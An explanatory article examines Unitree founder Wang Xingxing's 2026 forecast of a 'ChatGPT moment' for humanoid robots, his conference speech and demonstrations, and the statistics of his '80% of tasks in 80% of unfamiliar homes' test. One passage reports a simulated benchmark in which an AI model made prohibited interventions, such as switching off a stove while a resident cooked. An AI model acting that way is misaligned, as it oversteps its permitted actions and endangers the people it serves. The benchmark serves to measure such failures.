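# Wang Xingxing's August 2026 forecast of a "ChatGPT moment" for humanoid robots

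## Who is Wang Xingxing, and what is a "ChatGPT moment" for robots?

Wang Xingxing, born in 1990, is a Chinese engineer and the founder and chief executive of Unitree Robotics, a Hangzhou company that makes four-legged and humanoid robots. On 20 August 2026, the day after Unitree's shares started trading in Shanghai, he told the World Robot Conference in Beijing that a "ChatGPT moment" for robots was two to three years away at the fastest and five or even ten at the slowest, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026). In October, after OpenAI launched GPT-6, he said the moment could come within a year or two, according to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026).

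A ChatGPT moment is the point at which a technology becomes useful enough to spread quickly among ordinary users, as chatbots did after November 2022. By Wang's measure, robots reach that point when they can complete about 80% of the tasks people give them by voice or text in about 80% of unfamiliar settings. He is referring to embodied AI (usually called "embodied intelligence" in Chinese sources), which perceives and acts in the physical world through a body such as a robot.

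The World Robot Conference combines a trade fair with technical forums and robot competitions. The 2026 edition lasted five days and had more than 3,000 exhibits. Beijing Municipal Government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes* (2026) reports 557,000 visits, about twice as many as at the previous edition.

### From robot dogs to humanoids

Wang built his first humanoid, a small two-legged machine that cost about 200 yuan, in 2009 as a first-year student. Building it convinced him that humanoids were too hard, technically and commercially, and for years afterwards he was firmly against making them. He told the story at the same conference in August 2025, in a speech translated in Geopolitechs' *Current Robot's Embodied AI Remain Inadequate*.

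He then turned to four-legged robots, and between 2013 and 2016, while still a student, he developed a robot dog named XDog. Most robot dogs at the time used bulky, expensive industrial motors and drives. XDog used cheap brushless motors, and Wang said it cost 10,000 to 20,000 yuan in total to develop. It took second place in a Shanghai competition in 2015. After graduating, he joined the drone maker DJI, but press coverage of XDog drew a large response from roboticists, and he resigned to found Unitree in August 2016, according to his ICRA 2024 biography, *Xingxing Wang*. The Shanghai prize money was the company's first funding.

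Unitree still specialises in cheap hardware. The company makes its own motors, controllers, reducers (gearboxes that reduce a motor's speed to increase its turning force) and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, the most of any maker.

Unitree came to humanoids late and, by Wang's account, because customers pushed for them. In 2022 some customers placed orders and paid deposits for a Unitree humanoid before the company had begun to design one. Work started in early 2023, and the first model, the H1, took a little over six months. It stands 1.8 metres tall and weighs 47 kilograms. Unitree showed it in August 2023 and delivered the first that October, at about 650,000 yuan (around $90,000) each, according to Zhao (2025), in *Behind China's humanoid robot dance*. The G1 followed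 in May 2024, at 1.27 metres, 35 kilograms and a starting price of 99,000 yuan. By the summer of 2025 Unitree was offering the R1 from 39,900 yuan, about a sixteenth of the H1's price, though the R1 is much smaller.

Wang has also given a technical reason for the change. Early AI systems did one thing each, such as recognising faces. Newer ones can do many, and he argues that they need a body that can do many things too. In *Unitree founder Wang Xingxing to People's Daily* (Dou, 2025), he said this body should look human because more people like humanoids than dislike them. He also said that he oversees technology and products himself, and that he reads papers and writes code in the evenings. He therefore makes his forecasts as someone who works closely with the engineering and has a commercial interest in selling robots.

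Unitree became famous through the Spring Festival Gala, the Lunar New Year variety show put on by China's state broadcaster. Xinhua's *Spring festival gala highlights China's tech ambitions via robotics showcase* (2026) describes the gala as the most-watched television event in the world. Unitree's four-legged robots had appeared in 2021 with the singer Andy Lau, and Wang expected a similar effect when the company returned in January 2025. That night, 16 H1 robots twirled and tossed handkerchiefs as they danced the Yangko, a folk dance from the north-east, alongside 16 human dancers. Wang told Dou the response was "completely unexpected". Within a month he was sitting in the front row at a symposium that President Xi Jinping held for business leaders. South China Morning Post's *Meet Wang Xingxing, the young Chinese robotics star from Unitree* (2025) describes him as the youngest of an elite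 group that included the founders of Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent. In February 2026 Unitree's robots returned to the gala with a martial arts routine that included backflips and vaults over tables.

### From the "iPhone moment" to the "ChatGPT moment"

The phrase "ChatGPT moment" follows an earlier one, "iPhone moment." In February 2023 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said at the University of California, Berkeley, that ChatGPT had created an "iPhone moment" for artificial intelligence. ETCentric's *Nvidia Chief Suggests ChatGPT Marks an AI Inflection Point* (2023) explains that Apple's phone had shown millions of people what mobile computing could do, and that ChatGPT was doing the same for AI. ChatGPT's range impressed Huang most, since people used it for tasks as different as writing code, writing fiction and planning meals. He repeated the line the next month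 at Nvidia's conference and tied it to ChatGPT's more than 100 million users, according to NVIDIA's *GTC Keynote Wrap-Up*.

ChatGPT then replaced the iPhone as the standard of comparison. In January 2025 Huang said that the "ChatGPT moment for robotics" was "around the corner". A year later he told an audience in Las Vegas that it was "nearly here", while an Nvidia press release quoted him as saying that it had arrived. Fortune (2026) noted the discrepancy. Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) quotes his definition of the moment as the time when machines "begin to understand, reason and act in the real world". This is loose enough to fit both statements, since people can disagree for years about whether something has begun. Wang's 80% figures make his claim testable.

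OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had a million users in as little as five days. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) summarises a study by the bank UBS, which estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, making it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. As Fortune points out, large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, had already existed for several years. The experience of using one was new, because anyone could type a request in ordinary words, on almost any subject, and usually get something useful back.

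Wang's comparison with ChatGPT covers both the sudden change in public expectations and the breadth of use. In an April 2026 speech, he said that ChatGPT had changed how people saw language models and that embodied AI could have a similar moment. He connected this moment with generalisation, which means performing well on objects, places or tasks that differ from those seen in training. He said embodied AI will have crossed the threshold of practical use once humanoids generalise well enough to meet his 80% figures, according to Sina's Chinese-language report of the speech, *宇树科技王兴兴：具身智能的"ChatGPT时刻"有望在未来两到三年内实现* (2026).

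The analogy is loose because ChatGPT put a convenient interface on models that already worked, whereas Wang is still waiting for robotics models that work. In August 2025 he compared the state of robotics to the years just before ChatGPT, when the direction was clear but nobody had solved the problem. People could also use ChatGPT in browsers they already had, but somebody has to build, sell and maintain every robot, so a robot that passed Wang's test could still spread slowly.

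### How a robot fetches a cup

In his 2025 speech, Wang gave the household example of a robot that walks into a room it has never seen and, after a simple command, takes someone a bottle of water. Fetching a cup from an unfamiliar kitchen is much the same problem, and it illustrates what the parts of a modern robot do.

When someone says "bring me a cup" to a robot, a microphone picks up the words and software turns them into text. Cameras, often with a lidar or another depth sensor, capture the room, and joint sensors measure the angle of each elbow, hip and finger.

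All of this goes to a model, which in many current robots is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. A VLA takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements, typically as a short run of target positions for the arms and hands covering perhaps the next second. Developers train it largely on recordings of people steering robots through tasks, which pair each image with the movement the person chose at that instant. Many developers start from a model that has already learned from text and pictures on the internet, which helps the robot recognise a kind of cup it has never handled. In some designs, a larger model breaks the request into steps (open the cupboard, take out a cup, carry it back), and a second model moves the limbs for each step.

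The target positions then pass to a low-level controller, a smaller and much faster program that calculates how hard each motor should push, commonly hundreds of times a second. It also keeps the robot upright while an arm stretches towards the shelf. Engineers often train this part by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score, mostly in simulation because falls there do no damage. The motors turn the joints, the cameras take a new picture, and the cycle repeats. If the hand has stopped two centimetres short of the cup, the new picture shows the gap and the model has to correct it.

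Generalisation matters at nearly every step. Suppose the robot trained in a kitchen where the cups stood on an open shelf. In the new kitchen, they are behind a door that has no handle and opens with a push. The robot is as strong and well balanced as before, but its training may never have paired the sight of such a door with the push that opens it.

One proposed remedy is a world model, which predicts how a scene will change and which a robot can use to choose its actions. According to van der Hoeven's summary of Huang's account in *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, such a model has to capture what people learn as infants: how objects move, collide and fall, and that they persist when out of view. In the kitchen, a robot with a good world model could compare two ways of pulling a cup from a stack and pick the one that keeps the stack standing.

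Unitree tried a version of this in 2024. Its engineers trained a model to generate a video of a robot doing a task, then used the video to control a real robot. In 2025, Wang said this approach might progress faster than VLA models, which he called simplistic. He said it needs a great deal of computing power, although the video does not have to look good as long as it can control the robot's movement. World models can also produce training material. Nvidia's Cosmos, a set of models trained on 20 million hours of robotics and driving video, lets developers generate realistic artificial scenes to train robots and self-driving cars, according to Fortune (2025).

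### Rehearsed movement and movement chosen on the spot

Robots do very little of this choosing in a gala performance. The H1 robots of January 2025 had three months of preparation, and even the handkerchief trick relied heavily on a purpose-built device. Unitree's marketing representative told Zhao that one motor at the end of the arm kept the cloth spinning, while another let it fly out and then drew it back. Wang said in his 2025 speech that the dancing robots can learn any motion, but they learn it from motion data collected beforehand, and nobody can adjust or interrupt the fixed sequence once it starts. He called this an older generation of technology.

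The robots did handle some things live, using lidar to track their own positions on the stage and changing formation without a person steering them. The company's publicity uses the word "autonomous" for abilities like these. Unitree Robotics' *Kung Fu Meets Spring* (2026) describes the 2026 routine as the first "fully autonomous" martial arts performance by a group of humanoids, and the details it gives are about how the robots located themselves after a flip and corrected their positions mid-move. The market research firm IDC (2026) judged the same robots to be autonomous in their movement but largely pre-programmed and choreographed for the event.

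Unitree's fighting robots are somewhere in between. They can perform 15 to 20 moves in any order and keep going after being hit, but the matches still have human operators.

A backflip on live television is therefore good evidence about a robot's motors, balance and low-level controller, but weak evidence about whether it could find a cup, because people had decided what the robot would do months earlier. Wang made a similar distinction in 2025, when he said that existing hardware, including hands, was good enough and that AI was holding robots back. He said that most of Unitree's AI staff were working on useful tasks rather than performances, and that the company publicised that work less because its progress was not perfect.

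## What did Wang say in Beijing on 20 August 2026?

In his speech to the World Robot Conference, titled "From Exhibits to Products: The Next Decade of the Humanoid Robot Industry", Wang said humanoid robots could already do some simple assembly work, but were less efficient than people and needed retraining for every new task. He wanted them to generalise better before Unitree promoted them widely. He forecast that they might generalise well enough in two to ten years.

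Wang was the first speaker at the main forum that day, according to a China News Service report, *宇树科技董事长王兴兴：正在推动物理AI机器人自进化* (卢, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Unitree's shares fell about 19% that day, but Wang did not mention them. Jiemian News noted in *宇树上市后首度亮相* (2026) that he talked very fast and only about robots. In a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Unitree CEO predicts AI breakthrough for humanoid robots*, Georg Stieler of the robotics consultancy Stieler called Wang "notably sober about current capabilities" compared with the mood around the conference and the share listing.

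Several Chinese outlets published edited versions of the speech. NetEase's appeared the same day, and Sina carried it. The technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) published *王兴兴上市后首次公开演讲* in September, and the trade magazine 电子产品世界 ("Electronic Products World") published *从展品走向产品，王兴兴预判人形机器人的下一个十年* in October 2026. The three versions present the same argument but differ on a few numbers and one date.

They also agree on the order of his remarks. Wang opened with Unitree's stage shows, then moved quickly to factories and explained why the company was holding back. Next, he talked about training data and showed a series of new machines and demonstrations. He then turned to AI models and the forecast, and finished with a plan for AI to write and test robot control code.

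### From the stage to the factory

Wang started with robots as exhibits (*zhanpin*) rather than products (*chanpin*). For the kung fu routine at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala, Unitree recorded several dozen classic moves, trained the robots on them and put the most striking moves on stage. He said that video of the routine may have had tens of billions of views overseas, which would be several for every person alive. In February Unitree also staged a show at the Temple of Heaven in Beijing, where about 49 robots (50 according to Leiphone) performed without anyone steering them.

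He then said that Unitree had also been working for several years on getting robots to do jobs. In 2024 it began working with car makers to try robots on production lines, and it has put robots in its own factories for simple tests. Most of its AI staff still work on useful tasks for robots in homes and factories.

Wang said these trials have not led to wide use because robots can do some simple assembly, but less efficiently than a person. They also have to be retrained for each new task, he said, which slows deployment. He wanted the technology to generalise better before Unitree promoted it on a large scale, and he called limited generalisation the industry's biggest bottleneck worldwide. China Daily's *Unitree bets on 'self-evolving' AI to accelerate robot revolution* (2026) similarly reported that Unitree had held back from large-scale deployment because robots could not yet compete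 with people across a wide range of tasks.

How much each obstacle matters depends on where the robot works. If a factory wants a robot to load the same part into the same machine for three years, engineers can train it once and spread the cost over many repetitions, so the factory will care mainly about speed and reliability. A household robot might fold towels in the morning and clear a table in the evening, and the next household will have different towels and a different table. Retraining the robot for each of these would cost far more than the work is worth.

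Wang's case for putting generalisation first is therefore strongest for homes. In a factory, a robot that was fast enough could pay for itself on a fixed task without generalising much. This is consistent with his argument, which concerns wide promotion, and Unitree's own trials are in narrow settings of this kind. He did not say how much slower than people the robots are, so his speech does not show how close they are to paying for themselves in a factory.

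### Where the training data should come from

Wang then said that nearly all robots now run on AI, that AI depends on data, and that a company has as much AI as it has data, especially high-quality data. Unitree collects some data itself and works with outside companies to collect more, for its own use and for others.

Wang recommended combining a large amount of general data with a smaller amount from real robots. The general data would be used for pre-training, the first and broadest stage of a model's training. In NetEase's transcript, he describes it as including internet data. In the other two versions, he also mentions data from real people, which would cover recordings of people doing tasks. He considered both kinds essential and thought the pre-training data more important in terms of quantity.

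Wang included robot data because, he said, a model has to match the physical world. A video of someone opening a jar shows where the hands go and in what order, but not how hard a particular robot's fingers should grip or how far its wrist overshoots when it turns. Those facts depend on the robot, and developers can only get them by running it or simulating it very accurately.

Wang wanted the models to improve before he put many robots to work, but later in the speech he said that having more robots at work would produce more test data and so help the models improve. Developers can partly avoid this problem by using human and internet data, which they can gather without deploying any robots. Unitree's factory trials supply some of the remaining data. Wang did not say in this part of the speech how much data of either kind would be enough.

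### Movements made to order

In three of the demonstrations, unlike the kung fu, the robots worked out what to do after someone gave them an instruction or changed the scene. These demonstrations are the most relevant to useful work.

In one, a robot turned spoken sentences into movements. A voice asked it to hold both arms out level, walk forward a few steps and return to where it started. Software recognised the words and sent them to a remote computer, where a model generated the movement. The system then checked that the movement was sound before sending it to the robot. This took several seconds. Wang said another drawback was that the same sentence could produce slightly different movements on different days. He said he hoped working robots would eventually generate all their movements in real time.

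This is progress on following instructions, since nobody had rehearsed that exact sequence. But the robot did not pick up or move anything. When Wang introduced a later demonstration, he said the earlier system only generated movements and could not do a job. A variation in how high an arm rises is harmless in an empty space, but it could knock over a glass.

Another demonstration showed a robot tidying a meeting room. Unitree had collected data and trained the robot in one meeting room, and Wang said people could mess up that room however they liked and the robot would tidy it. A single model handled all seven or eight tasks involved, switched between them by itself, and could carry on when someone interfered. Wang said Unitree had filmed the video in one take.

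The robot was slow. Its end-to-end model turned camera images into movements without hand-written rules and had to compute what to do at every step, which Wang said made the motion less smooth. He had chosen the task because companies have many meeting rooms that get untidy, and because it was useful but not especially difficult.

This demonstration was the closest Wang came to showing a job that someone might pay for. It combined several tasks, and the objects could be anywhere in the room. But the robot had trained on that kind of scene, so the demonstration shows how well it handles a new arrangement of objects and little about how it would handle a new room. Wang also gave no success rate. An uncut video can't be spliced together from the best moments of several attempts, but it doesn't show how many other attempts failed.

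The third demonstration combined speech with handling objects. Someone asked a robot to put a medicine box "up here", and it replied that it would move the blue box from the third shelf. When asked how many boxes it could see, it correctly listed three, one red, one blue and one yellow. A multimodal model, which handles images as well as language, let it connect the words with its camera images. Wang said the robot was not repeating a fixed movement and could cope with interference.

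In NetEase's transcript, the request did not name a colour. The robot may have identified the box from something else in the scene, or the editors may have shortened the instruction. The task is a simplified version of fetching a cup, with three boxes of different colours, and it does not show what the robot would do with a crowded bathroom cabinet.

### Sprinters and a rideable robot

Wang also said that a modified Unitree H1 had passed 10 metres a second in April, which he called a record for humanoids at the time. He said Unitree might later put wheels on it.

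Unitree had spent little more than three months on a newer, faster prototype. Wang gave its top speed as 12.65 metres a second (Leiphone, which calls the robot "Superman", reports 12.66). That is slightly faster than Usain Bolt's top speed of roughly 12.4 metres a second during his 100-metre world record in 2009. Wang said the prototype could also jump higher than any human has.

Like the backflips, these speeds demonstrate motor performance and balance, but few jobs in a home or factory need either at that level. Stronger legs would not have helped the robot in the meeting room, which was delayed by the time its model took to select an action.

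The largest machine in the speech was the GD01, a robot that carries a person in its chest and can walk on two legs or four. Wang told Campbell (2026, *The Robots Cometh*) that he had the idea after watching a mixed martial arts fight, when he thought of making a bigger robot for boxing and then one big enough to ride in. At the conference he said it was more than three metres tall and weighed about 500 kilograms with someone inside. He compared it to an off-road vehicle, useful for transport over difficult ground but unsuited to homes or cities. Walking on four legs makes it steadier and better at getting over obstacles. Unitree had begun taking orders at prices starting at 3.9 million yuan, according to Electronic Products World.

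Wang also spoke briefly about four-legged robots. The As2-W, which has wheels on its legs, weighs about 20 kilograms (25 according to Leiphone), can carry heavy loads for its size and is largely rainproof. Wang hoped people would use it for things like hiking, and said Unitree had made it more agile with technology from its humanoids. A smaller model, the As2, was already available on the shopping sites JD.com and Taobao. Carrying a load is simpler than tidying a room because the robot does not need to handle objects, so a machine that only carries things could become a product well before a general-purpose humanoid does.

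Leiphone reported that Wang spent more time on when robots will be able to work in factories and homes than on how fast they can run and how high they can jump.

### Starting, shelving and resuming world models

Wang then named two main schools of AI models for controlling robots, vision-language-action models and world models, and said that people had heard most about world models this year.

Unitree began building a world model based on video generation, but found by the end of the same year that the results were not very good and put the work aside for a while. In 2025 it took up the approach again and invested heavily in it. NetEase and Leiphone date the first attempt to 2020, while Electronic Products World dates it to 2024. The later year is more likely because it matches Wang's 2025 speech and because video generation was still very crude in 2020.

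The episode is relevant to judging his forecast because Unitree has already backed an approach, dropped it and returned to it within a short time. Wang presented world models as a direction the company was pursuing in a field that had not settled on one method. He did not claim that the second attempt had succeeded.

Reuters reported that world models are Unitree's largest investment in money and staff, but in all three Chinese versions Wang said this about AI models in general, just before he began talking about world models. Reuters also reported that he said Unitree was "lagging behind" in the real-world use of physical AI. The closest remark in the Chinese versions is about robotics as a whole, where he said developers had so far made relatively little use of AI in their own work.

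### What he meant by "the next decade"

Wang then gave the forecast, with the 80 percent test as the threshold. He blamed the wait mainly on errors in the last few centimetres or millimetres of a movement, and said the industry would certainly solve them in the coming years. On his slide, he described the industry as moving towards a ChatGPT moment. He also presented what Unitree calls the self-evolution loop, in which an AI agent writes robot control code, tests it, has it scored and revises it. He labelled this plan "preliminary research" on the slide.

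Apart from the forecast, Wang gave few dates for the decade in his title. He argued mostly about the order of events. Companies would first try robots in a few factories, then the models would learn to handle new objects and places, and only then would humanoids sell widely as workers. That order would hold even if generalisation took ten years, but little or none of the decade would then be left for selling the products, compared with eight years if generalisation took two.

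This makes the argument hard to prove wrong by any particular year, but other developments could count against it. If factories bought large numbers of humanoids for fixed tasks while the robots still failed in unfamiliar places, wide use would not have needed generalisation first. If robots began to generalise well and customers still did not want them, price, safety or reliability would matter more than Wang allowed.

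Wang ended by recalling the first World Robot Conferences that Unitree attended, in 2017 and 2018. According to China Science Daily, he said that robots were now improving faster and faster, and that he expected future progress to be somewhat quicker than he had estimated.

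## What would a robot have to do to pass the 80 percent test?

Wang gave two versions of his test in a row on 20 August. In the transcript on Sina, he first said that embodied AI would more or less have reached its ChatGPT moment when someone could take a robot to any unfamiliar place or home and it could complete about 80% of tasks. He then restated the test as about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings. The second version is less strict, because a robot could fail in one out of five unfamiliar settings and still pass.

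Press reports gave one version or the other. Quiroz-Gutierrez gave the single 80%, and Yicai's *宇树上市后，王兴兴首场公开演讲谈了具身智能ChatGPT时刻* (2026) gave the double 80%. 吴, 路 and colleagues (2026), in *2026世界机器人大会 专题*, gave the single 80% but wrote "everyday tasks". That word is not in Sina's transcript, and it would make the test easier by excluding skilled or unusual jobs.

### From a bottle of water to a "double 80%"

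In August 2025, Wang's test had no percentage. *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years* (Liu and Qiao, 2025) reports that he used the bottle-of-water errand from his speech that month, and told reporters that the robot would have to hand the bottle to one person sitting in a large group. A developer could pass that version by having a robot practise one errand in many rooms.

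Wang introduced the 80% figure that November at the Hongqiao International Economic Forum in Shanghai. Global Times' *王兴兴:我们一直在推进让机器人"真的干活"* (2025) quotes him describing it as a simple idea that was "not necessarily accurate". He said a robot in an unfamiliar everyday setting should manage about 80% of the tasks people give it by voice or text, such as fetching a glass of water or taking something to a journalist. He added that neither the place nor the object could have appeared in training.

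The Next Web's *Unitree's founder says robots are nearing a 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026) dates the double 80% to this forum, but the Global Times quotation includes only one 80% figure. English reports from the time also give only one. City News Service's *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence* (2025) mentions about 80% of tasks, and China Daily's *Global experts chart future of humanoid robotics at CIIE forum* (2025) mentions 80% success at unfamiliar tasks.

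Wang had added the second 80% by December 2025, when he gave an interview to China's state broadcaster. 纯钧 (2025), in *宇树科技CEO王兴兴:具身智能"ChatGPT时刻"或在未来一两年到来*, calls the measure the "double 80%", meaning 80% success in 80% of unfamiliar environments, on voice instructions alone. Wang gave both figures again in March 2026, when he asked an audience to imagine him bringing a robot to their venue. ITHome's *宇树王兴兴：具身智能"ChatGPT时刻"有望最快两三年内到来* (2026) quotes that speech alongside a vaguer version from July, in which robots would perform many basic functions in "most" unfamiliar settings. The double 80% has therefore been his usual wording since December, and in August he presented it as the actual measure.

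### What the second 80% changes

A robot that completes 80% of its tasks in four homes out of five and none in the fifth would pass the double 80%. If it has the same number of tasks in every home, it completes 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of them overall. It would fail the single 80%, whether Wang meant that figure as a minimum for each home or as an average across homes.

But some robots that would complete more tasks than the 64% robot would still fail the double 80% test. A robot that completed 75% of tasks in every home would fail because no home would reach 80%. A robot that completed every task in half of all homes and 60% in the other half would average 80%, but it would fail because only half the homes would reach 80%. Passing depends on how many homes reach that threshold, and how far the others fall short makes no difference.

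Buyers would see it in much the same way. A family whose robot can't get through the kitchen door won't care that it does well on average. A company could tolerate such failures if it could predict them, because it could check each customer's home before delivery and decline the sale if the robot wouldn't work there. Otherwise, one customer in five would return the robot.

### Kinds of task and numbers of attempts

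"About 80% of tasks" could mean 80% of the kinds of task or 80% of the attempts. In a household with ten kinds of chore, it could describe a robot that always succeeds at eight of them but can't iron or change a duvet cover, or a robot that can do all ten but succeeds on only eight attempts out of ten.

The robot that can't iron is much more useful. Its owner soon learns not to give it the ironing and can leave it unsupervised on everything else, whereas the other robot's owner has to check every job. The first robot's success rate also depends on what people ask for. If half of all requests were for ironing and duvet covers, it would complete only 50% of all requests.

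Wang's August wording fits either meaning. But at Hongqiao and in December he also spoke of a success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed, so the 80 percent more naturally refers to attempts.

On that reading, a household that makes 20 requests a day will see four failures a day on average, or nearly 1,500 a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of a day without any is 0.8 to the 20th power, or about 1.2%, which works out to one such day roughly every three months. With a 99% success rate, the household would see one failure every five days on average.

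### What Wang left open

Wang has not specified which tasks count or how much each one counts. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a robot's performance as an average over a chosen range of environments, which differ in features such as tasks, objects and lighting. The same robot can therefore score differently depending on the range chosen. For example, a robot that succeeds at 95% of fetching jobs and 30% of cooking jobs would score about 85% in a household where 17 of every 20 requests are for fetching and the rest are for cooking, but about 63% if requests were split equally between the two.

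After a few weeks, people also stop asking for things the robot gets wrong, so its success rate rises even if the robot hasn't improved. If a company reported the success rate for requests from long-standing customers, the figure would be accurate but of little use for predicting how the robot would perform in unfamiliar homes.

He has not set a time limit either, and his own meeting-room robot was slow. *LocoManiLab* (2026), a simulated testbed for humanoids that move around and handle objects, offers one way to set a limit, using demonstrations in which people steer the robot through each task. The robot gets twice the average length of the demonstrations, or the length of the longest one if that is greater, with a fixed minimum for short tasks. 吴 and colleagues reported that Gao Jiyang, founder of the robot company Galaxea, told the August conference that robots now work at 70% to 80%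 of human efficiency. That presumably describes jobs the robots have trained for, and a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen may need longer.

Retries would greatly lower the success rate a robot needs on each attempt. If it may try each task twice, and a failed attempt doesn't affect the next one, it needs a success rate of only 55% per attempt to complete 80% of tasks. With three tries, it needs about 42%. Some failures rule out a second try, such as dropping a glass and breaking it.

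Human help could hide even more failures. A remote operator who took over whenever the robot got stuck could raise its success rate from 50% to nearly 100%, and the resident might not know. A fair test would count any takeover as a failure, but it should probably let the robot ask which cup the person wants, since a human helper would ask too.

Wang's definition also doesn't mention damage. Under it, a robot that knocks over a lamp while bringing the water has still completed the task. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) proposes a minimum record for tests of robot hands that includes slips, damage to objects and limits on contact force.

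Safety needs its own count because a pass rate alone would treat a prohibited action the same as a cup left on the wrong shelf. In *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated benchmark in which AI models direct a robot and household devices, Google's Gemma model did nothing prohibited in the main house. In ten other homes, it made prohibited interventions in 15 episodes, and it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking in seven of the eight homes that included a cooking task.

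A robot that scores well over one afternoon may also fail to sustain that performance. In *具身智能的"ChatGPT时刻"，可能不会同一天到来* (2026), 吴怼怼 asks whether a robot can repeat a job hundreds or thousands of times and recover from its own failures, neither of which Wang's test covers.

### A test that someone could run

An independent organisation could settle most of these points in advance. It could ask a few hundred households to keep a diary of their chores, then build a task list weighted towards the most common ones. It would recruit a separate group of homes at random and keep their addresses from the developer. In each home, the resident would make 20 requests from the list, in their own words and with their own belongings. The robot would get one attempt at each and could correct a fumble within the time limit, perhaps twice as long as the resident takes. The organisation would count human takeovers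 and breakages as failures, list dangerous acts separately and publish every result.

The developer would also have to disclose enough about the training data to show that the homes were unfamiliar. Of the new tasks in LocoManiLab, 123 are in rooms the model has trained in and only 11 are in new rooms. Wang's test requires new rooms and, by his Hongqiao wording, new objects too.

The number of attempts follows from a standard formula. If p is the expected success rate and d is the margin of error, then at 95% confidence

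n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

For p = 0.8 and d = 0.05, this gives about 246 independent attempts. A robot that succeeded in 80% of them would probably have a true success rate between 75% and 85%. To rule out a true rate below 80% with the same confidence, it would need to succeed in about 85% of them.

Robotics papers usually report far fewer attempts. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* puts the typical number for robot hands at 10 to 20 real trials per condition, without confidence intervals. At a success rate of 80%, 20 attempts leave a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. In *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026), a robot assembled a gear in 25 of 30 attempts, or 83.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 66.4% to 92.7%. Even on that one task, 30 attempts are too few to tell whether the robot's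 true success rate is above or below 80%.

The figure of 246 assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts in the same home are not. If the kitchen is too dark for the cameras, the robot may fail at everything it tries there. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other physical systems, warns that trials can be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. If a developer ran all 246 attempts in one flat, the results would reveal little about how the robot performs in other homes.

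HomeLoop compared Gemma's results on 174 pairs of homes and tasks, covering ten homes, with its results on the same tasks in the main house. Gemma passed 42.0% in the ten homes, against 60.3% in the main house. Of the 11 tasks it had passed in the main house, it failed nine in at least one other home. A simple scripted program completed all 174, so the tasks were possible. The comparison covers only one model in simulated homes, but a real test in a single home could mislead in the same way.

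Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of attempts per home and r measures how alike the results within a home are, from 0 to 1. Nobody has measured r for Wang's test. If r were 0.2, a test with 20 attempts per home would need 4.8 times as many attempts, or about 1,180 in 59 homes. Adding attempts in each home would help very little, because the test would need about 49 homes even with unlimited attempts in each.

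Those numbers are for the average success rate. The double 80% also depends on the share of homes that reach 80%, and each home counts as only one observation of that share. A margin of error of five points would take about 246 homes, or 4,920 attempts at 20 per home. Sixty homes would give a margin of about ten points.

Even then, chance would affect each home's result. A robot with a true success rate of exactly 80% in every home meets both of Wang's definitions, but it would complete 16 or more of 20 requests in only about 63% of homes. The organisers might wrongly conclude that it had failed the test. It would need a true rate of about 84% to pass in 80% of homes. The organisers could avoid this problem by making more requests per home, or by using a statistical model that separates chance failures from real differences between homes.

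A test of this size would be expensive but feasible. RoboArena, a scheme for comparing robot models on real machines, has run more than 600 attempts across seven institutions, according to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a way to run fewer trials by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which cut the number by up to 70% when comparing two robot models. Part of that saving came from giving credit for partial progress. Wang's test could not do this, because a robot that carries a cup only halfway to the sofa has failed the task.

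Simulation can replace some real trials, but not many. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a method that pairs real trials with simulated ones. It needs up to a quarter fewer real trials when the two sets of results match closely, but no fewer when they don't match. Homes full of unfamiliar belongings are probably among the harder places to simulate well.

### Is 80% enough?

Whether 80% is good enough depends on how much time a failure wastes compared with how much a success saves. At that rate, the robot succeeds four times for every failure, so it is worth using as long as a failure wastes less than four times what a success saves. If putting away a pile of toys saves the owner two minutes, a failure can waste up to eight. Most tidying failures waste less than that, since the owner just picks up the toy the robot missed. This assumes the owner doesn't have to stand and watch,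 which would use up the time saved.

The same calculation gives a very different result for tasks involving a stove or a child's medicine. At 80%, a robot that fetched a daily medicine would fail about six times a month. Some failures would be harmless, because the robot would come back with nothing and a parent would notice, but bringing the wrong box could be far worse. If one such mistake does a thousand times as much harm as a correct delivery does good, the robot has to be right about 99.9% of the time to be worth using. This use is plausible, since one of Wang's own demonstrations in August had a robot moving a medicine box.

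How a robot fails therefore matters as much as how often. A robot that completes 80% of requests and says it can't do the rest could be a good product for many people, but one that silently gets the rest wrong would need supervision all day. Both would get the same score on Wang's test, so a maker whose robot passed could still sensibly keep it away from the medicine cabinet and the stove.

Wang defended the threshold in the December interview, saying there was no need to demand 100% success because the double 80% would already show that the technology was general and broadly usable. The figure is reasonable evidence of generality, though it would be a poor safety standard, and Wang has not offered it as one. A robot that managed most of what strangers asked for in most of their homes would be very different from one that repeats a trained job, even if it were too unreliable to trust with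 cooking.

### Would passing bring mass adoption?

Despite the name "ChatGPT moment", the test does not require robots to come into wide use quickly once one has passed. Wang said at Hongqiao that his company or any laboratory in the world might achieve the goal, so one prototype could pass before anyone could buy it. The test sets no limit on price, noise or battery life.

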